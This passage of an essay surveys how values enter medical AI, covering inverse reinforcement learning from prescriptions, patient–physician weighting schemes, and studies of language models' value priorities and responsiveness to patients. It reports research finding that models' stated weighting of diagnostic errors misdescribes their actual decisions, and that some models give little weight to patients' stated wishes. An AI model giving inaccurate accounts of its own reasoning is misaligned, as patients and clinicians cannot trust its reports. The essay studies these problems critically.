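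In simulations, the method works well if doctors usually choose the best treatment. With a true weight of 0.25 and doctors who chose the best treatment 80% of the time, estimates from 100 patients averaged 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.05. When doctors chose it only 60% of the time, the average was 0.34 and the standard deviation 0.24. Increasing the number of patients to 500 brought the average back to 0.25 and reduced the standard deviation to 0.08.

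### Antidepressants in bipolar disorder

People with bipolar disorder have episodes of depression and mania. Antidepressants may relieve the depression but can set off mania, so doctors have to weigh one against the other. Luckett and colleagues used data from the part of STEP-BD, a large study of the disorder, in which doctors prescribed as they thought best. In the table, lower symptom scores are better, and $\omega$ is the weight on depression.

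| Model | Average weight on depression | Estimated chance of best treatment | Depression score | Mania score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight and same chance for all patients | 0.039 | 43.1% | 2.336 | 0.857 |
| Same weight, chance varies | 0.039 | 44.0% | 2.324 | 0.838 |
| Both vary | 0.334 | 44.8% | 2.321 | 0.804 |
| Doctors' actual prescriptions | – | – | 2.480 | 0.868 |

By these estimates, all three learned policies would improve both kinds of symptom, whatever the weight. The simplest policy mainly avoids antidepressants for patients with a history of substance abuse.

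The weights are hard to believe. A weight of 0.039 on depression means that preventing one point of mania is worth preventing about 25 points of depression, ten times the average depression score. At 0.334, it is worth preventing two points. When Luckett and colleagues replaced mania with side effects, the three models' weights on depression were 0.601, 0.100 and 0.378. A preprint of the paper, also titled *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* (2017), used fewer patient characteristics in the comparison with mania. Its weights were 0.115 and 0.173, where the published version has 0.039 and 0.334. Patients' values can't have changed between these analyses, so the modeling choices must account for much of the variation.

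The estimated chance of receiving the best treatment, 43 to 45%, is another warning sign. Luckett and colleagues prove that the true weights can be recovered from the data if doctors are always more likely than not to choose the best treatment. The weights might still be recoverable when this condition fails, but estimates below 50% are hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors are roughly following patients' interests.

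For example, suppose doctors chose the best treatment for 60 of 100 patients under one weight, but for only 35 under another. If every patient is assumed to have the same chance of getting the best treatment, the second weight fits better, because a 35–65 split is further from even than a 60–40 split. The program would then select the second weight, even though it implies that doctors were wrong most of the time. Requiring that chance to be above one half would prevent this.

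### Values, mistakes and missing information

Doctors can also appear to be wrong because the records omit something they knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is best for the rest. Doctors always choose correctly, but the dataset doesn't include blood pressure. An analyst using ordinary methods would conclude that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

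The method assumes that the doctors were nearly right and looks for the smallest patient-specific adjustments to the reward that would explain their choices. In intensive care records of patients with low blood pressure, a standard reward matched 63% of treatment decisions, and the adjustments raised this to 89%. Some improvement is inevitable when every patient gets an individual adjustment, and the method can't identify what is missing, which could be a bedside observation or what the patient asked for.

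More complete records would not be enough to infer the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that researchers can't separate what people want from how they make mistakes using behavior alone, even if they prefer the simplest explanation. They have to add an assumption about which choices count as errors.

For example, suppose an antidepressant improves depression by 3 points and worsens mania by 1. A doctor who gives both symptoms equal weight should prescribe it, but will withhold it if he wrongly believes that it worsens mania by 4 points. Luckett's method uses the drug's estimated real effects, so if the doctor consistently made such decisions, it would infer a weight on depression below 0.25. That weight would reflect the doctor's false belief rather than the patient's preference, and the learned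 policy would continue to withhold the drug.

Unequal treatment could be misread in the same way. In the version with varying weights, the weights can depend on characteristics such as race and insurance. If doctors prescribe differently to uninsured patients because of cost, the estimated weights can show this as a difference in what those patients value. A test in the bipolar study rejected the hypothesis that all patients had the same weight (p < 0.001), but no individual characteristic had a clear effect in the comparison of depression with mania. The method also assigns the same weight to any two patients with the same recorded characteristics, even if they want opposite things.

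*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes learning from clinicians more directly, by treating their overrides of an AI system's recommendations as evidence about what it should recommend. The aim is for overrides to become less common as the system learns the judgment behind them. That would be useful where clinicians have knowledge the system lacks, but a falling override rate measures agreement with clinicians, and the system could still give advice that patients would reject.

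### When patients and providers disagree

Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, keep the two groups' judgments separate. They simulated 10,000 cases, each with one true outcome, such as whether a patient takes a medication as prescribed. A language model produced two numerical representations of each case, one from the viewpoint of the community, including patients, and one from the viewpoint of physicians. A small network scores both, and PiPrO combines them:

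$$\text{combined score}=\alpha\times\text{community score}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{physician score}.$$

The program learns $\alpha$ from simulated feedback on its predictions. Community members rate every case, but some of their labels are randomly reversed. Physicians rate only some cases, and their labels are biased toward predicting that patients will take the medication.

As community labels became noisier, $\alpha$ moved toward the physicians, and as physician labels became more biased, it moved toward the community. If only one group was unreliable, optimizing for the raters' approval often pushed $\alpha$ close to 0 or 1, leaving one group with almost no influence. Yet predictions of the true outcome were most accurate when $\alpha$ was between about 0.4 and 0.6, so giving that group more weight would have improved them.

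The simulation treats disagreement as error around a single truth. This is reasonable for predicting whether someone will take a drug, but many disagreements between patients and providers are about values. Templin and colleagues cite a choice experiment on cholesterol drugs in which both groups considered six features. Patients ranked the risk of liver damage first, how they would take the drug second, and how often they would take it third. Providers ranked the last two of these below all the other features.

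If designers applied PiPrO to this choice and treated the fall in cholesterol as the true outcome, patients who turned down a stronger drug to avoid injections would look like unreliable raters, and $\alpha$ would shift toward the physicians. If the designers used patients' satisfaction instead, the physicians would look biased. By choosing the outcome, the designers would decide whose priorities the program favored before it learned anything.

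Fixing $\alpha$ in advance would make that decision visible but no easier. Suppose that patients score a drug 0.9, physicians score it 0.2, and the system recommends anything above 0.5. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the combined score is 0.55 and the system recommends the drug, but lowering $\alpha$ to 0.4 reduces the score to 0.48 and the system no longer recommends it. It makes more sense to ask the two groups different questions, because physicians and trial data are the better source on what each drug is likely to do, while patients know better how much each effect matters to them. The back pain method divides the questions this way, but it needs the questionnaires that summaries and prescriptions were supposed to replace.

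## Medical language models: whose values shape the advice

Patients and doctors can now ask a language model which treatment to choose, and nobody has to define a reward first. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) gave an early example of how much the answer can depend on the role in the prompt. They described to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a 14-year-old boy whose height had always been at the 10th percentile. His growth hormone level peaked at 8 ng/mL in a test, which is below the normal range in the US, where it starts at 10, but within it in many other countries, where it starts at 7.

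Prompted to act as a pediatric endocrinologist seeking insurance approval, GPT-4 wrote a letter urging that a boy start growth hormone as soon as possible. Prompted as the insurer, it wrote a letter refusing to pay, and prompted as the boy's parents, it warned him of unnecessary health risks. Both letters cited the fact that the boy's bones were a year ahead of his age, but the endocrinologist's letter gave it as a reason to hurry and the insurer's as evidence that he was growing normally.

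Two of the three prompts told GPT-4 which conclusion to reach, so the example mainly shows that it could argue for whichever side the user chose. None of the prompts asked it to write as the boy, who might think that even a chance of an extra 2 cm was worth two years of daily injections.

Without an assigned role, a model gives a default answer that depends on its training. Developers first train it to predict text, then hire people to write sample answers and rank its outputs. For InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, about 40 contractors did this work. Their rankings record which answers they liked, and nobody followed up patients to see how the advice turned out. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) argues that a chatbot therefore imitates conversation about treatment without calculating which option is best for the patient. This claim is too sweeping for current models, which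 can do the calculation if someone supplies the probabilities and the patient's values, though users often supply neither.

### What models favor by default

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models and 25 US physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. One dilemma was whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them. The researchers labeled each recommendation as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or not affecting (0) four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing the patient's interests against other people's).

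They estimated how much weight each model gave to these values with the logit formula used in discrete choice experiments. If $\Delta_v$ is the first recommendation's label for value $v$ minus the second's, the probability $p$ of choosing the first satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_v w_v\Delta_v.$$

Suppose the first option promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, while the second promotes beneficence and leaves autonomy unaffected. The first option then scores 1 point higher on autonomy and 2 points lower on beneficence. With weights of 1.2 on autonomy and 0.4 on beneficence, the weighted sum of these differences is 0.4, which gives the first option a 60% chance of being chosen. If the weight on autonomy drops to 0.4, that chance falls to 40%.

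As a share of total weight, autonomy received 43.7% from the physicians as a group but only 6.1 to 12.8% from four models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro). Each case stated what the patient or their representative wanted, so a low share suggests that these models readily recommended something else when another value was at stake. The other eight models were no further from the physicians' group profile than most individual physicians were.

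The exact shares are less reliable than the comparison with physicians. When other physicians relabeled the cases, the order of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models, but GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from the physicians. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.2, partly funded the study.

The models were also very consistent. Each answered every case 10 times, and the typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of cases. The physicians often disagreed with one another, and in 24 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. A single physician might be just as consistent as a model, so consistency isn't a fault in itself. But a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can get a second opinion from another, while asking the same model again will usually produce the same advice.

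### Whether stated preferences change the advice

Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested four models on a cancer case and a heart case. Each case included either no stated preference or one of 12 patient statements, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. Each model rated how aggressive its own recommendations were on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a statement | Changes in the expected direction |
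|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 62.5% |

Every response acknowledged the patient's values, but the models' ratings changed by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. When the patient stated no preference, the most and least aggressive models differed by 1.5 points. In these two cases, the choice of model could therefore matter more than what the patient said.

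The right size for these changes is harder to judge. Statements about risk moved the ratings by about 1.2 points on average, and statements about autonomy moved them by less than 0.4. The smaller effect for autonomy is reasonable, since wanting to make one's own decisions doesn't imply wanting milder treatment. One of the patients had chest discomfort, which doctors may need to investigate whatever the patient's general outlook. The ratings come from the models themselves, and no clinician checked them.

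Basu then tried six changes to the prompt with GPT-5.2 on the heart case. Requiring the model to score each treatment on several criteria raised the share of changes in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%, or one more statement out of eight. Requiring it to list the patient's values first made its ratings slightly less responsive. None of the differences was statistically significant.

Chandak and colleagues similarly found that three models sometimes changed their recommendations when the patient's values changed, but usually did not. Reversing the value-related sentences in a case changed the recommendation 23% of the time, compared with 3% for repeating the case unchanged and less than 9% for only rewording it.

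### Whether models ask

A patient who has not stated any goals depends on the model to ask about them. *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (Weinstein, 2026), written with the physician Ogan Gurel, describes a retired teacher with an abnormal heart rhythm. An AI symptom checker had favored an invasive procedure, but the teacher mainly wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren. Medication and monitoring suited those goals better. The title overstates the problem, since a model can ask the same question the doctors asked.

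It is less clear whether models do ask about the patient's wishes. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one option, although the models could have replied that the answer depended on the patient. This is weak evidence that they fail to ask, because the cases already included the patient's wishes. *PrinciplismQA* (2025) found that most models gave technically correct information about ethical dilemmas without pointing out which principles were in conflict. The models Chandak and colleagues tested did better, mentioning on average 86% of the relevant values on both sides. They may have been better models, or the cases may have helped by spelling out two opposing options.

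Newer tests score the conversation. *MedConsultBench* (2026) scores a model from 0 to 1 on each of three things and averages the results: asking about the patient's values, presenting more than one reasonable option, and explaining the trade-offs. A model that never asks about values can still average 0.67, and the average doesn't reflect whether the final recommendation fits the patient's answer. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) checks whether a model respects stated preferences and involves the patient in choosing, but its examples are the choice of specialist, the type of visit and the timing. A model could do well on all of these and still ignore how a patient weighs survival against side effects.

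A more modest use is to help patients work out what they want before they see a doctor. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, a feasibility study of a chronic joint disease that begins in childhood, found preliminary evidence that a language model could do this. Rheumatologists rated most of the model's outputs acceptable for safety and for acknowledging what patients had said. Agreement on which treatment to recommend was low, so the investigators do not consider the model ready to recommend treatment without a doctor.

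### Value-flexible design and its critics

The debate about values in medical AI began before chatbots. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, criticized IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted cancer treatments into green (recommended), amber (to consider) and red (not recommended). Watson ranked treatments by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning. Doctors could look up side effects, but these did not determine the ranking.

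McDougall objects that any ranking needs a standard, and this one puts time without cancer ahead of how the patient feels. Because the list looks like a medical finding, a patient with other priorities may not notice the value judgment behind it. McDougall warns that fixed and hidden values could bring back paternalistic medicine. McDougall's proposed remedy is "value-flexible" AI, which responds to each patient's goals and helps doctors discuss them. In the two-drug example, such a system would rank drug A first for a patient who wanted the longest life and drug B first for one who wanted the most quality-adjusted months.

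The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall had confused AI in general with machine learning, overlooked how large datasets could make treatment more personal, and failed to separate advice from decisions. The second objection does not address patients' values. More data can improve a prediction of how a drug will affect a particular patient, but it cannot show whether that patient would accept the side effects.

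The third point is stronger, because Watson only advised, and the oncologist and patient could reject its list. But Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, in *Ethics of medical AI*, acknowledge that Watson produced its own ranked solutions and that doctors could do anything from barely consulting it to letting it decide. In an experiment, intensive care doctors also changed their fluid doses after seeing AI advice, which suggests that advice can shape treatment even when doctors keep the final say.

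Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, proposed testing the disagreement by measuring value congruence, or how well the treatment a patient chooses fits that patient's values. Researchers already use this measure to study decision aids for patients, and it could show whether a system like Watson helps or hinders patients. Early evaluations of Watson instead measured agreement with oncologists, which does not show whether the oncologists chose what their patients wanted. One IBM-funded study found 96.4% agreement for lung cancer, counting a case as agreement if the oncologists' choice appeared anywhere in Watson's green or amber lists.

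### Letting patients set the threshold

Values also determine how likely a disease must be before a system recommends acting on it. In a 2022 commentary in *Nature Medicine*, Birch, Creel and colleagues argued that this threshold should depend on the patient. Following up a suspicious scan risks an unnecessary procedure, while ignoring it risks missing a serious condition, and patients weigh these risks differently, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

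Suppose that a missed cancer is $R$ times as bad for a patient as an unnecessary biopsy. If the probability of cancer is $p$, a biopsy is the better choice when $Rp>1-p$, or

$$p>\frac{1}{1+R}.$$

The threshold is 10% for a patient with an $R$ of 9 and 20% for one with an $R$ of 4. If a scan shows a 15% chance of cancer, the first patient should have the biopsy and the second should not. The formula also works for a treatment that helps only people who have the disease. In that case, $R$ is the harm of missing treatment divided by the harm of having it unnecessarily.

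Birch and colleagues suggest that software either show the probability and leave the threshold to the doctor and patient, or calculate a recommendation from a questionnaire about the patient's attitudes to risk. They accept that the wording of the questions could affect the answers and that many patients don't know that screening can find cancers that would never have harmed them. Some patients will have no clear preference, so a system still needs a default threshold, and its designers have to decide whose values it should reflect.

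Language models may not apply a patient's threshold reliably. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a disease and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. They then calculated which penalties for each kind of error best explained the decisions. These penalties accounted for 61 to 82% of decisions, whereas the penalties the models reported when asked accounted for only 24 to 58%. A patient who asked such a model how it weighed the risks could easily get a misleading answer.

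When the prompt specified the costs, the models usually adjusted in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. GPT-5 moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of tests with extended reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. The tasks were simplified diagnoses, so performance on treatment choices could differ. But applying a threshold takes only one line of arithmetic, so ordinary software can do it more safely, using a probability whose accuracy doctors have checked.

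### Patients, hospitals and insurers

The parties in the growth-hormone case also have financial interests. In *Medical AI's cost-benefit dilemma*, an October article for Axios, Owens and Bettelheim (2026) ask whose interests clinical AI serves. Bob Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, tells them that tools that seek the best care for every individual would put society "on a path toward bankruptcy", while tools that favor cost-effectiveness would revive talk of "death panels". He adds that companies design chatbots for patients to hold their users' attention, which may not serve their health.

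Some of these conflicts are already in court. Patients and families are suing UnitedHealth, alleging that it used a predictive tool called nH Predict in place of physicians to decide when rehabilitation or nursing care should end. The company denies using the tool in coverage decisions. A similar suit accuses Humana of applying a standard recovery time to patients who needed longer.

*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a summary of a 2026 paper by Goldberg and colleagues, describes a hypothetical 60-year-old man with back pain. An AI system tuned for a hospital paid for each service recommends an MRI scan, while one tuned for an insurer recommends waiting and physical therapy. Doctors could defend either recommendation, so the man would have no reason to suspect that money had influenced the advice.

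Models may also reflect an institution's outlook without deliberate tuning. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 cases, each with two defensible options. All the models favored justice over the other three values, choosing it in 57 to 70% of the cases that offered it. They most often chose a form of justice that considers whether an expensive treatment takes too much of a limited budget, and less often one that gives priority to the sickest.

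The odds that OpenAI's GPT models chose autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual was making the decision as when a committee was. At that ratio, a model that chose autonomy in 40% of committee cases would choose it in 79% of individual ones. However, the investigators compared different cases instead of changing the decision-maker within the same case, so other differences between the cases could explain part of the gap. Committees also decided nearly all the cases involving justice, and a committee that divides a budget should consider fairness. The risk is that a model will apply the same reasoning when a patient asks what would be best for them.

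Goldberg and colleagues propose "Values In the Model" labels, which would show how a system resolves test cases and whether its choices are closer to those of patients, clinicians or insurers. One label per model may be too coarse, since GPT-5.2 in Basu's study rated its default advice 4.0 for the heart case and 3.0 for the cancer case. Patients also disagree with one another, so an individual patient can't learn from a label whether the advice fits. Wachter's proposal to give clinicians several recommendations and explain the trade-offs of each is more useful at the bedside.

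Those trade-offs should include cost, shown separately from the benefit to the patient. Suppose drug X has a utility of 0.80 for a patient and costs \$50,000, while drug Y has a utility of 0.75 and costs \$5,000. An insurer may have good reasons to pay only for Y. If the system recommends Y without mentioning cost, the patient will probably assume it is the better drug for them. The patient can make an informed choice to accept Y, appeal or look for another way to pay if the system reports that X suits their goals slightly better but costs more than the plan will pay.
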